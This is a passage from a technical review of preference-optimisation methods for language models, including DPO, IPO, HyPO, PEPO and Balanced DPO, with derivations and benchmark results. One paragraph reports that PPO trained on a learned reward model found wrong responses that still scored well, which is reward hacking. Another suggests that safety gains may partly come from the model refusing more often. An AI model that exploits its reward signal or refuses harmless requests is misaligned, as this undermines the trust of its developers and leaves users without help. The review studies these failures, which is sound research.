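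AuxDPO, the proposed remedy, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that would not affect the RLHF solution. In the example, $\theta$ shifts probability between $y_1$ and $y_2$, so adding the same amount to both rewards would not move $\theta$ from its starting point under RLHF. With $\theta = -0.5$, the implicit rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, up to a constant. Adding 1.5 to the first two gives 1, 2 and 0, which have the correct differences between rewards. AuxDPO therefore reaches $\theta = -0.5$ whichever comparisons are most common.

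It still does not reach RLHF's value of −1 here. The restriction comes from an approximation that is accurate only when $\beta$ is large and the policy stays close to the reference model.

In practice, AuxDPO learns one extra number for each response in the dataset and uses a penalty to enforce the restriction approximately. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general dataset of chat preferences, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The model answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. When they trained it on pairs made from MMLU-Pro itself, it scored 46.6% after DPO and 52.0% after AuxDPO.

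These gains are large, but the comparison has no RLHF run, so it does not show that AuxDPO came closer to RLHF. The extra numbers may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing pairs that are hard to fit. Even a model with billions of parameters has far more possible responses than parameters, so some mismatch is nearly certain, though the theory does not quantify it. But a more flexible model can fit many comparisons at once, so reversals as stark as the one in the example should be less common.

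### When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly

Preference training often leaves rejected responses more likely than chosen ones, contrary to what many people expected. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most of the models tested scored below 60% on common preference datasets. Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, both trained with DPO, each scored 42% on one dataset, or 54% and 53% respectively with a correction for length.

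They also calculated what perfect training would achieve. Let the log-probability gap be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. If a share $p$ of labellers prefers the chosen response, the best policy has

$$\text{gap}^* = \text{gap}_{\text{ref}} + \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Under both DPO and RLHF, the best policy can favour the rejected response even when most labellers prefer the chosen one. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model's gap (the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) is −10, so the rejected response is about 22,000 times as likely. If 90% of labellers prefer the chosen response, the best policy has a gap of about 12 and ranks the pair correctly. At 73%, the two responses are about equally likely. At 60%, the gap is about −6, so the best policy still gives the rejected response a higher probability.

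Perfect training would still have ranked most pairs correctly, but the real models scored 19 to 59 percentage points below the typical ideal score. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses the reference model's ranking, and that the final ranking depends largely on the reference model's probabilities.

These models had about 7 billion parameters and dated from 2023 and early 2024. The researchers did not propose ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Chosen responses tend to be longer, which lowers their probability. A model that almost always writes detailed answers may still give a particular short answer a higher probability than a particular long one, because it spreads its probability over many long answers. Ranking accuracy and win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to another model's) rose together early in training, but moved in opposite directions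 once the model was far from its reference model.

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that such wrong rankings break the link between the two methods. Take the pair with a reference gap of −10, and suppose that DPO raises the gap to −6. With $\beta = 0.1$:

- The margin is $0.1 \times (-6 + 10) = 0.4$.
- The loss falls from 0.693 to $-\log \sigma(0.4) = 0.513$.
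- The rejected response is still about 400 times as likely as the chosen one ($e^6 \approx 403$).

DPO therefore rewards improvement over the reference model, so a policy can lower its loss while still ranking the rejected response above the chosen one. Yang and colleagues call the region where this happens the undesirable solution space. Their main theorem is that DPO and RLHF have the same objective only if the best RLHF policy ranks every chosen response above the rejected one. For this pair, that requires a true reward difference of more than 1, which is equivalent to a preference share above 73%.

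But a wrong ranking does not by itself make DPO differ from RLHF. A gap of −6 would be RLHF's optimum if 60% of labellers preferred the chosen response. The theorem's proof constructs a policy with a slightly larger gap than that optimum and a lower DPO loss, but it counts only the labels that favour the chosen response. Once the other 40% of labels are included, raising the gap above −6 increases the loss. If all the labels favour one response, DPO and RLHF can differ even when the reference model ranks the pair correctly, because a larger gap always lowers the DPO loss. According to the paper's own appendix, the substitution in DPO's derivation works whichever response the best policy ranks higher.

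The paper is more convincing as a warning that matching RLHF does not guarantee correct rankings. With Llama 3 8B Instruct and $\beta = 0.1$, Yang and colleagues estimated that the best RLHF policy would rank 45.5% of pairs wrongly. Larger reward differences would lower this figure. The average correction to the gap was only 0.20, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02. If this were a true Bradley–Terry reward, labellers would be almost evenly split on a typical pair.

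To correct the rankings, they add a term to the RLHF objective that rewards a larger gap, and derive a DPO-like loss from it:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta(\text{gap}_\theta - \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}) - \gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)\right)$$

The subtracted term raises the margin the policy must reach, so a policy that has only slightly improved on the reference still gets a large gradient. With a large enough $\gamma$, the best policy ranks every training pair correctly, but it is no longer the ordinary RLHF policy. The formula also sets enormous targets for long responses, so a usable implementation needs rescaling. For a response with a log-probability of −40 under the reference model, $1/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is about $2 \times 10^{17}$.

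The method is called Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO). CPO more often stands for Contrastive Preference Optimization, an unrelated method that doesn't use a reference model.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the constrained method won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was larger when the researchers first made the reference model worse by fine-tuning it on rejected responses. With that model, DPO's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were between 15% and 17%, and the constrained method's were between 24% and 28%. This is good evidence that DPO recovers poorly from a bad reference model, but it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The experiment also didn't include RLHF, so it doesn't show whether RLHF would have recovered better.

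### Premature satisfaction

When the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, this also affects how quickly DPO learns. The gradient weight on a pair shrinks as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this premature satisfaction in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*.

In the example above, the weight falls from 0.5 to 0.40 when the gap reaches −6, and to 0.27 when the two responses become equally likely. That slows learning but doesn't stop it. The slowdown is much greater for pairs that start with larger gaps. In the data that Yang and colleagues measured, the standard deviation of the reference gap was about 47. A pair that starts at −47 has a weight of only 0.009 by the time its gap reaches zero.

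A better reference model helps only partly. Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3 8B as references, and even the best-aligned one ranked about 45% of the UltraFeedback training pairs wrongly. Their solution, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), replaces the reference gap with zero whenever it is negative:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta(\text{gap}_\theta - \max(0, \text{gap}_{\text{ref}}))\big)$$

For the pair in the example, this raises the loss from 0.513 to 1.04 and the gradient weight from 0.40 to 0.65. Pairs that the reference model ranks correctly keep the ordinary DPO loss.

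Replacing DPO with HyPO, with nothing else changed, raised the share of test pairs ranked correctly from 55.9% to 60.4%, which still left about 40% wrong. HyPO's responses won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons with DPO's. The full method, which also uses a better reference model and an extra margin, beat DPO by an average of 8.9 percentage points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 models. Without those two additions, the lead was about 4.7 points. HyPO also beat DPO on a 12-billion-parameter model, the largest in the study.

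Yang and colleagues tried a similar clipped loss on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The resulting model had a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for their constrained method. They don't report a score for ordinary DPO with the same judge and reference model, so we can't tell from this test whether clipping helped.

The fading is premature only if the goal is to rank the chosen response higher. When labellers are nearly evenly split on a pair, RLHF would also leave much of the reference model's preference in place, and HyPO pushes the model past that point. Yuan and colleagues also point out that when a label is wrong and the reference model is right, HyPO pushes the model harder towards the mistake than DPO does.

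### When the choice of comparisons changes the answer

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the policy is flexible enough, how often each pair of responses appears doesn't affect the result, as long as the comparisons link all the responses. The result does depend on these frequencies if preferences don't follow the model.

Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 95% of the time. A beats both B and C, but if each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their total wins. B comes first because it beats C so often, so DPO would raise B's probability the most.

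In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) study this effect mainly for Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO with a squared loss. IPO's best policy has a simple form:

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \frac{1}{\beta} \sum_{y'} \mu(y')\, P(y \succ y') + \text{constant}$$

Here $\mu(y')$ is the probability of sampling $y'$ for a comparison, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the probability that people prefer $y$ to $y'$. A response's score is its average win rate against the sampled responses. If the sample contains equal shares of A, B and C, B ranks first with a score of 0.617, and A scores 0.567. If 80% of the sample is B and the rest is split equally between A and C, A ranks first with 0.59, and B scores 0.535.

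The researchers prove that no fixed sampling distribution puts the overall winner first for every possible set of preferences. For any particular set with an overall winner, some distribution does, and it can favour the better responses. But developers don't know the preferences in advance, so they can't tell from this result alone which distribution to use.

Sampling matters more when training runs in rounds and each round uses responses from the previous round's policy. Ministral's online DPO does this continuously. The paper models such a loop with two settings: $\lambda$, the share of sampled responses that come from the current policy, and $\alpha$, which controls how far the reference model moves towards that policy.

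If preferences form a cycle, the loop may never settle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability $\frac12 + a$. With the original reference model and the rest of the sample spread evenly over the three responses, IPO oscillates when

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2 \lambda^2}{3\beta^2} > 1$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL coefficient, whereas the paper defines it as the inverse. With 75% win rates, $\beta = 0.1$, a fixed reference model and only on-policy samples, the left side is about 2.1, so the policy keeps shifting towards whichever response beats its current most likely one. If half of the sample comes from the even mix, the left side falls to about 0.5, and a policy that starts near equal probabilities settles at equal probabilities.

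When preferences have a clear and consistent order, training can make the policy's responses less varied. If each round uses the latest policy as its reference model, the KL penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round but not how far it moves in total, so the policy eventually puts all its probability on the top response. Keeping some weight on the original reference prevents this complete collapse, although the policy can still become very concentrated if $\beta$ is small or $\lambda$ is large. DPO reportedly shows the same overall pattern.

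To test the theory, they built small preference tables from NVIDIA's HelpSteer dataset, each covering four responses, and simulated 3,000 rounds. Of these tables, 118 had cycles and 4,924 had a consistent order. Both oscillation and collapse appeared as predicted. The simulations solve every round exactly and involve no language model, whereas developers usually run far fewer rounds and stop each one early. The results are therefore better evidence about which settings raise the risk than about how soon a large model would show either problem. Cycles were rare even though the researchers compared each pair on a randomly chosen quality, which makes cycles easier to produce, so loss of variety is the more likely problem in practice.

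### What the statistical guarantees cover

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the error from preferences that break the Bradley–Terry model, from limits of the network, and from a limited number of pairs.

To measure departures from the Bradley–Terry model, they use the log-odds of each preference, $f(y, y') = \log \frac{P(y \succ y')}{P(y' \succ y)}$. If these are differences between rewards, they must cancel around any triangle of responses:

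$$f(A,B) + f(B,C) + f(C,A) = 0$$

In the example with A, B and C, the sum is $0.41 + 2.94 - 0.41 = 2.94$. The preferences contain no cycle, yet no set of rewards can reproduce them, because under the Bradley–Terry model A would have to beat C about 97% of the time instead of 60%. Wills and colleagues call the average squared sum over triples of responses the triangle-curl. They prove that when it is above zero and preference probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, DPO's loss cannot reach its theoretical minimum. A bigger network doesn't help, because the limit comes from the preferences. Gopalan and colleagues describe a separate problem, in which the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model but the policy is too limited.

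Their main guarantee concerns how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other response, compared with the reference model. The shortfall from the best possible rate is at most

$$\sqrt{2 \times \text{excess loss}}$$

where excess loss is the average loss minus its theoretical minimum. If the excess loss is 0.02, the rate is at most 20 percentage points below the best possible one. If it is 0.005, the shortfall is at most 10 points.

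A change in the gap from −10 to −6 counts as a success under this measure, so the guarantee does not cover ranking accuracy. The guarantee can also hold when the chosen response becomes less likely, and the researchers say it doesn't show that generated responses improve.

The guarantee extends to a finite number of pairs for simple ReLU networks with bounded scores, but this result doesn't cover transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, or comes within a known amount of it. One of its error terms can grow with the size of the network, so the bound is probably too loose to be useful for a model with billions of parameters.

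The theory assumes that either response in a pair has some chance of being preferred, and that both are drawn independently from the same distribution. Olmo 3's reasoning pairs break both assumptions because the chosen response always comes from the larger model and the rejected one from the smaller.

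## Does training on pairs overfit them?

Researchers use the word "overfitting" for at least four different results of training on preference pairs:

- The model ranks every training pair correctly, including pairs with wrong labels.
- The policy moves to extremes, giving some responses probabilities near 0 or 1 whatever the value of $\beta$.
- The model's responses get worse with further training even though the loss keeps falling. Researchers also call this over-optimisation.
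- The model memorises particular examples from the data.

The evidence is strongest for over-optimisation. A model can reach perfect accuracy on its training pairs, but in one well-known case this did no visible harm. The mathematical form of the DPO loss pushes the policy towards extremes, although training usually stops long before the policy gets there. There is much less evidence on memorised text. Some researchers also count forgetting, the loss of skills from earlier training, as overfitting. Studies have found it in some settings and improvement in others.

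### When all the labels agree

If every label on a comparison favours the same response, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it. The loss is 0.127 at a margin of 2, 0.018 at 4 and 0.0003 at 8.

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) explain in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* why the KL penalty does not prevent this overfitting. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that always wins must have an infinitely higher reward than the one it beats. The KL penalty for putting all the probability on the winner is finite. If the two responses are equally likely under the reference model, it is $\beta \ln 2$, or about 0.07 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 6.9 with $\beta = 10$. The infinite difference in reward outweighs this penalty, so the best policy never produces the losing response, however large $\beta$ is.

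Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the labels for a pair usually all agree. Suppose 80% of people would prefer response A to response B. The margin should then settle at about 1.39, since $\sigma(1.39) \approx 0.8$. But a single label can't reflect this split, and 20% of the time it favours B. Even with three labels per pair, all three agree 52% of the time.

This argument treats each pair separately, but a language model uses the same parameters for all of them. If similar pairs have conflicting labels, a larger margin on one pair can raise the loss on another, so the total loss can reach its minimum at finite margins. No such minimum exists when the model can rank all its training pairs correctly and keep enlarging the margins.

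RLHF has the same problem in theory, since developers fit its reward model to the same labels. Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit. Its scores then stay finite, so the KL penalty can balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it on language models. Developers can also keep DPO's margins finite by stopping training early.

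### A loss with a finite target

To remove the infinite target, Azar and colleagues start from a more general objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \tau\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies responses for comparison, $\tau$ has the same role as $\beta$ in RLHF, and $\Psi$ is any function that never decreases. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds, $\log \frac{q}{1-q}$, and preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, this objective has the same best policy as RLHF and DPO. But log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its score, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

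Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), which the previous section introduced, uses the probability itself, so $\Psi(q) = q$. A response's score, its average win rate against $\mu$, therefore cannot exceed 1. Let $h$ be the difference between the two log-ratios in a pair:

$$h = \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

The quantity $h$ is DPO's margin without the factor $\beta$. Under IPO's best policy, $h$ equals the difference between the two responses' average win rates, divided by $\tau$.

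Nobody knows these win rates, but Azar and colleagues prove that individual labels can take their place. The target for $h$ becomes $1/\tau$ if the first response won and 0 if it lost. Any single target is wrong, but the errors cancel on average, provided both responses come from the same distribution. Each pair then counts twice, once in each order. With the winner first, the target is $1/\tau$. With the loser first, the log-ratio difference is $-h$ and the target is 0. The average of the two squared errors is

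$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{\tau}\right)^2 + h^2\right] = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2 + \text{constant}$$

The IPO loss is therefore

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(h - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

DPO always pushes a pair's margin $h$ up, though less strongly as $h$ grows. IPO's push falls to zero at $h = \frac{1}{2\tau}$, and above that value IPO pushes the margin back down.

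Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model and equally common in the comparisons, and $y_1$ always beats $y_2$. Half of $y_1$'s comparisons are with itself, which count as 50% wins, so its average win rate is 0.75. That of $y_2$ is 0.25. The best value of $h$ is then $0.5/\tau$, and the probability of $y_1$ is $\sigma(0.5/\tau)$:

| τ (or β for DPO) | IPO's target for h | Probability of y₁ under IPO | Limit under DPO |
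|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.993 | 1 |

At $\tau = 0.1$ the two limits look almost the same, but for long responses the difference is large. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO's margin is only 0.5 when $h$ reaches 5, and its loss is still 0.474. In the earlier worked example, $h$ had already reached 10.

IPO limits only the difference between the two log-ratios. Like DPO, it therefore doesn't keep each response's own probability close to the reference model's, as Jiang, Huang and Wei (2024) note in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*.

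### Does IPO work better?

Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO on tiny problems with no prompt and three possible responses. The policy had three parameters, and each run lasted 18,000 steps. In one dataset, A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C, once each. The policy trained with DPO ended up always choosing A at every value of $\tau$ they tried, while the one trained with IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\tau$ was high.

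Another experiment included a response, C, that never wins. DPO reduced its probability to zero at every $\tau$, while the drop under IPO depended on $\tau$. Such responses are common in real data. If every response appears in only one pair, half of them never win. The paper's account of this experiment contains an error, though. It lists only comparisons between A and B, and neither loss would push C's probability down on those comparisons alone, so the list probably omits one that C lost.

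These experiments confirm the theory under conditions that suit it, with few responses and very long training. *(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared the methods on a small language model with 124 million parameters. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as reaching 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6 by writing "4+6=10,10-2=8,8*3=24". After SFT, it solved 43.5% of new puzzles whose combination of target and number count had appeared in training, and 8.8% of puzzles whose combination had not.

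The researchers then made 86,000 pairs, each with a correct solution from the SFT data and a wrong one from the model, and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). DPO needed a large $\beta$ to remain stable and avoid overfitting on familiar puzzles. Even with the best $\beta$, it did no better than the SFT model on unfamiliar ones. IPO was much less sensitive to $\beta$. The paper's main text says that IPO improved results on unfamiliar puzzles, but a figure caption says that neither method improved generalisation. The experiment is therefore good evidence that IPO is easier to tune on this task, but not that it generalises better.

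Reinforcement learning also overfit when it used a learned reward model. PPO improved for about 2,500 steps, then fell below the SFT model as it found wrong responses that scored well. It kept improving when it was trained on the true reward. These runs replaced the KL penalty with a different restriction, so they don't test standard RLHF, but they show that a separate reward model is not enough to prevent overfitting.

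IPO's regularisation can also make a model learn less. Jiang and colleagues trained Mistral 7B for one epoch on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The average score on standard benchmarks was 58.3% after SFT, 59.1% after IPO and 62.0% after DPO. All runs used the same learning rate, which may suit DPO better than IPO.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data*, tried IPO to reduce overfitting. They trained Llama 3 8B to write text resembling private data on users' devices. Each device scored the samples, with added noise to protect privacy, and the researchers paired the best of ten samples with the fifth best. They used the synthetic text to train a smaller model to predict the next token. The smaller model's accuracy was 68.6% when Llama was trained with DPO and 67.1% when it was trained with IPO.

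This is one comparison on an unusual task, and a different $\tau$ might have closed the gap. The procedure already limited overfitting, since every round used new pairs and the researchers kept the best checkpoint. IPO helps least in such a setting, because DPO trains too briefly on any one pair to push its margin very far.

### Perfect accuracy on the training pairs

*Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that overfitting the labels can be harmless. After one epoch of DPO on UltraFeedback, Zephyr 7B had perfect accuracy on the training pairs, meaning that essentially every margin was positive. Yet its scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two chat tests judged by GPT-4, did not get worse. The best model had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. After more than one epoch of SFT, however, longer DPO training made the model worse.

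These results are compatible because training accuracy measures how the model scores a fixed set of responses, most of which it would never write itself, while chat scores measure the quality of what it does write. A model could therefore fit the labels perfectly, including the wrong ones, and still write better answers than it did before fine-tuning.

More than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, according to estimates cited in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025). Im and Li studied how random label flips affect DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method with a hinge loss. Their theory covers a simplified setting with two groups of prompts and one-token responses. If the groups are distinct enough and the dataset is large enough, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly. The share of wrong labels it can tolerate approaches one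 half as the dataset grows. It needs many more pairs when the groups overlap more.

As the researchers flipped more labels in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell at a rate that also depended on how distinct the groups were. But the theory applies only while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. It explains why scattered label errors can have little effect on a short training run, but it doesn't show that training until the model fits every label would be safe.

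### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that quality can fall even during the first epoch. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC to train Pythia models of several sizes to summarise Reddit posts. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates first rose and then fell. This happened with all three losses, so a finite target like IPO's does not prevent it.

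Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, found the same pattern over several epochs. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and measured each model's win rate against its starting point on AlpacaEval 2. With DPO, all three win rates rose for the first few epochs and then dropped substantially. One of the models started from the same SFT model as Zephyr. Zephyr's three epochs of DPO may have ended before the decline began, so the two studies agree better than they might seem to.

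A validation set does not solve the problem. Barla and colleagues got a worse model by picking the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs than by picking the one with the highest win rate. The responses in UltraFeedback come from a mixture of other models, including GPT-4, so even held-out pairs are weak evidence about the text that the trained model writes.

A fixed dataset also leaves the policy free to move towards responses outside the dataset. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, warn that such a policy can have a low loss and still behave badly. They suggest either strengthening the pull towards the reference model or sampling new pairs from the current policy. Several of them also worked on the original IPO paper, and they repeat its diagnosis that DPO lacks this stronger pull.

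### An ensemble with a guarantee

Barla and colleagues propose a different remedy, Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO). It treats disagreement between several models as a sign that the data are not enough to determine how good a response is.

Developers split the pairs into equal subsets and train a separate small set of added weights on each one. They use DPO's loss with a positive number added to the margin, so each model needs a smaller margin to fit a given preference. In the theory, this number is smaller when there is more data. It is about 0.69 if a response has won 8 of 10 comparisons and 0.10 if it has won 80 of 100. In practice, the researchers chose the number by hand and found that it made little difference.

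To generate text, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any of the models assigns to it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. (A correction for each prompt first puts the models on a common scale.) Take two models and three possible responses:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Lower value | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
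| C | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Each model gives high probability to one response that is unlikely under the other. Those two responses lose most of their probability to the one that is likely under both.

Rescaling requires a sum over all responses, which nobody can calculate for a language model. PEPO avoids the sum by drawing a response from one model and accepting it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any model gives it, divided by that model's own. If it rejects the response, it draws again. In the example, PEPO always accepts A or C from model 1 but accepts B only one time in nine. Sampling takes longer the more the models disagree. The main experiments use a faster version that takes the lowest probability for each token instead of for the whole response.

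The guarantee compares PEPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. The shortfall in the RLHF objective is at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, where $N$ is the number of pairs and

$$C^* = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_y \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

measures how well the data cover the responses that $\pi^*$ produces. If $\pi^*$ always gives a response that makes up half of the data, $C^*$ is 2. Comparable guarantees for DPO depend on the largest such value for any policy. If some possible response makes up only a thousandth of the data, that value is at least 1,000, even if no good policy would ever use the response. PEPO's guarantee therefore holds up when the data leave bad responses unexplored.

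Earlier methods have similar guarantees, but developers must know the distribution that produced the responses. PEPO doesn't need this information, which matters for datasets like UltraFeedback. However, its proof assumes a finite table with a separate entry for every prompt and response, and the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of possible responses. A language model has so many possible responses that the guarantee is of no practical use for it.

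In experiments, PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off, without the later drop seen with DPO. This happened with ensembles of two models in the 7-billion-parameter runs and three in the Llama runs. Larger ensembles did worse in the 7-billion-parameter runs because each model had less data. At their best epochs, PEPO beat the starting model 76.1% of the time with Llama and 87.2% with Mistral, compared with 70.7% and 82.8% for the better of two rival methods designed to prevent over-optimisation. PEPO also beat DPO on a 34-billion-parameter model.

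However, developers using PEPO must run several models to generate each response. They also cannot train the result further, because it is not a single set of weights, so PEPO suits only the last stage of training.

### Larger margins and worse safety

In safety training, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute overfitting to pairs in which the model "comprehends" one response much better than the other. They measure comprehension by how much the prompt reduces the model's average uncertainty about each token of the response:

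$$I(x,y) = H(y) - H(y \mid x)$$

They took 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half of them with unsafe prompts, split them at the median difference in $I$ between the two responses, and ran DPO on each half. The imbalanced half produced larger margins during training but worse safety scores. With Mistral 7B, the model trained on the balanced half scored 1.28 percentage points better on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and 4 points better on the unsafe prompts in XSTest. Qwen2 7B showed a similar pattern.

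Larger training margins with worse test results are consistent with overfitting. But the two halves contain different pairs, so the results could also arise because the imbalanced pairs are easier to tell apart and teach less about safety. Comparing training margins with margins on held-out pairs would have tested for overfitting more directly.

Their method, Balanced DPO, multiplies the two log-ratios in the DPO loss by different weights:

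$$\lambda_w = \frac{2\,I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \lambda_l = \frac{2\,I(x,y_w)^{\alpha}}{I(x,y_w)^{\alpha} + I(x,y_l)^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1.5$, the value they used, a chosen response with twice the $I$ of the rejected one gets a weight of 0.52, and the rejected response gets 1.48. A further factor keeps the total strength of the update close to DPO's.

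On StrongREJECT, the share of safe responses from Qwen2 7B was 80.5% before training, 84.0% after DPO and 92.0% after Balanced DPO. Balanced DPO's gain over DPO was smaller for Mistral (70.3% to 73.5%) and similar for Vicuna 7B (78.9% to 85.6%). It's not clear that balancing caused the improvement. On Qwen2, the weights alone raised DPO's score by 1.3 points, the further factor alone by 2.6, and both together by 8.0.

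The safety tests also contain only harmful prompts, so some of the gain could come from the model refusing more often in general. XSTest includes harmless prompts that could have been used to check this, but Zhao and colleagues used only the harmful ones.

### Forgetting earlier training

Jiang and colleagues tested whether preference training damages unrelated skills. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a scene, or on a set of mathematics problems, and then trained it on HH-RLHF. The mathematics tests were GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems):

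| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84.1% | 80.1% | 81.7% |
| GSM8K | 64.8% | 58.9% | 58.5% |
| MATH | 17.0% | 12.9% | 12.2% |

IPO's mathematics score fell slightly more than DPO's, so its finite target did not reduce the loss there. Scores rose on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and is closer to the content of HH-RLHF.

In another of their runs, the HellaSwag score rose from 77.3% to 82.0% after DPO. That model had gone through SFT on the chosen responses from HH-RLHF, not on HellaSwag. So DPO doesn't always damage this skill, and the losses are more likely to come from DPO weakening the effects of earlier, specialised training.

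To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues kept training on the SFT data alongside the pairs. Scores then rose to 86.1% on HellaSwag and 67.1% on GSM8K, and fell only to 16.0% on MATH. This is an effective way to keep a known skill, but these results don't show that skills outside the SFT data would survive.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, examined what happens when developers run DPO twice with different goals. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders. Accuracy here is the share of held-out pairs on which the model favours the chosen response more than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change:

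| Dataset | First objective | Second objective | Accuracy on first objective after stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | Coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | Verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless | Helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful | Harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% |
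| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | Honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | Instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% |

The second stage reduced accuracy on the first objective in five of the eight cases but never eliminated the whole gain. On UltraFeedback, training on one objective also improved accuracy on others. Training on instruction following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

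The average margin can rise even as accuracy falls, because a minority of pairs with very large margins can raise the average while many others get worse. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin rose from 0.62 to 1.23, while accuracy fell by 10 points.

Bhandari and colleagues found little sign that the two objectives pull the model in opposite directions. Their gradients were almost at right angles in every case, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. The researchers consider gradual drift and differences in signal strength more likely causes, but call this evidence only suggestive. The study scored fixed responses from a single model family, so it doesn't show how much the change would affect the text users see.

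### Memorised preference data

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tested whether an outsider could tell which pairs a model had trained on. They ran 100 steps of DPO on Gemma 2 2B with pairs from HH-RLHF. For each pair, they calculated the margin per token, assuming that training pairs have larger margins than others.

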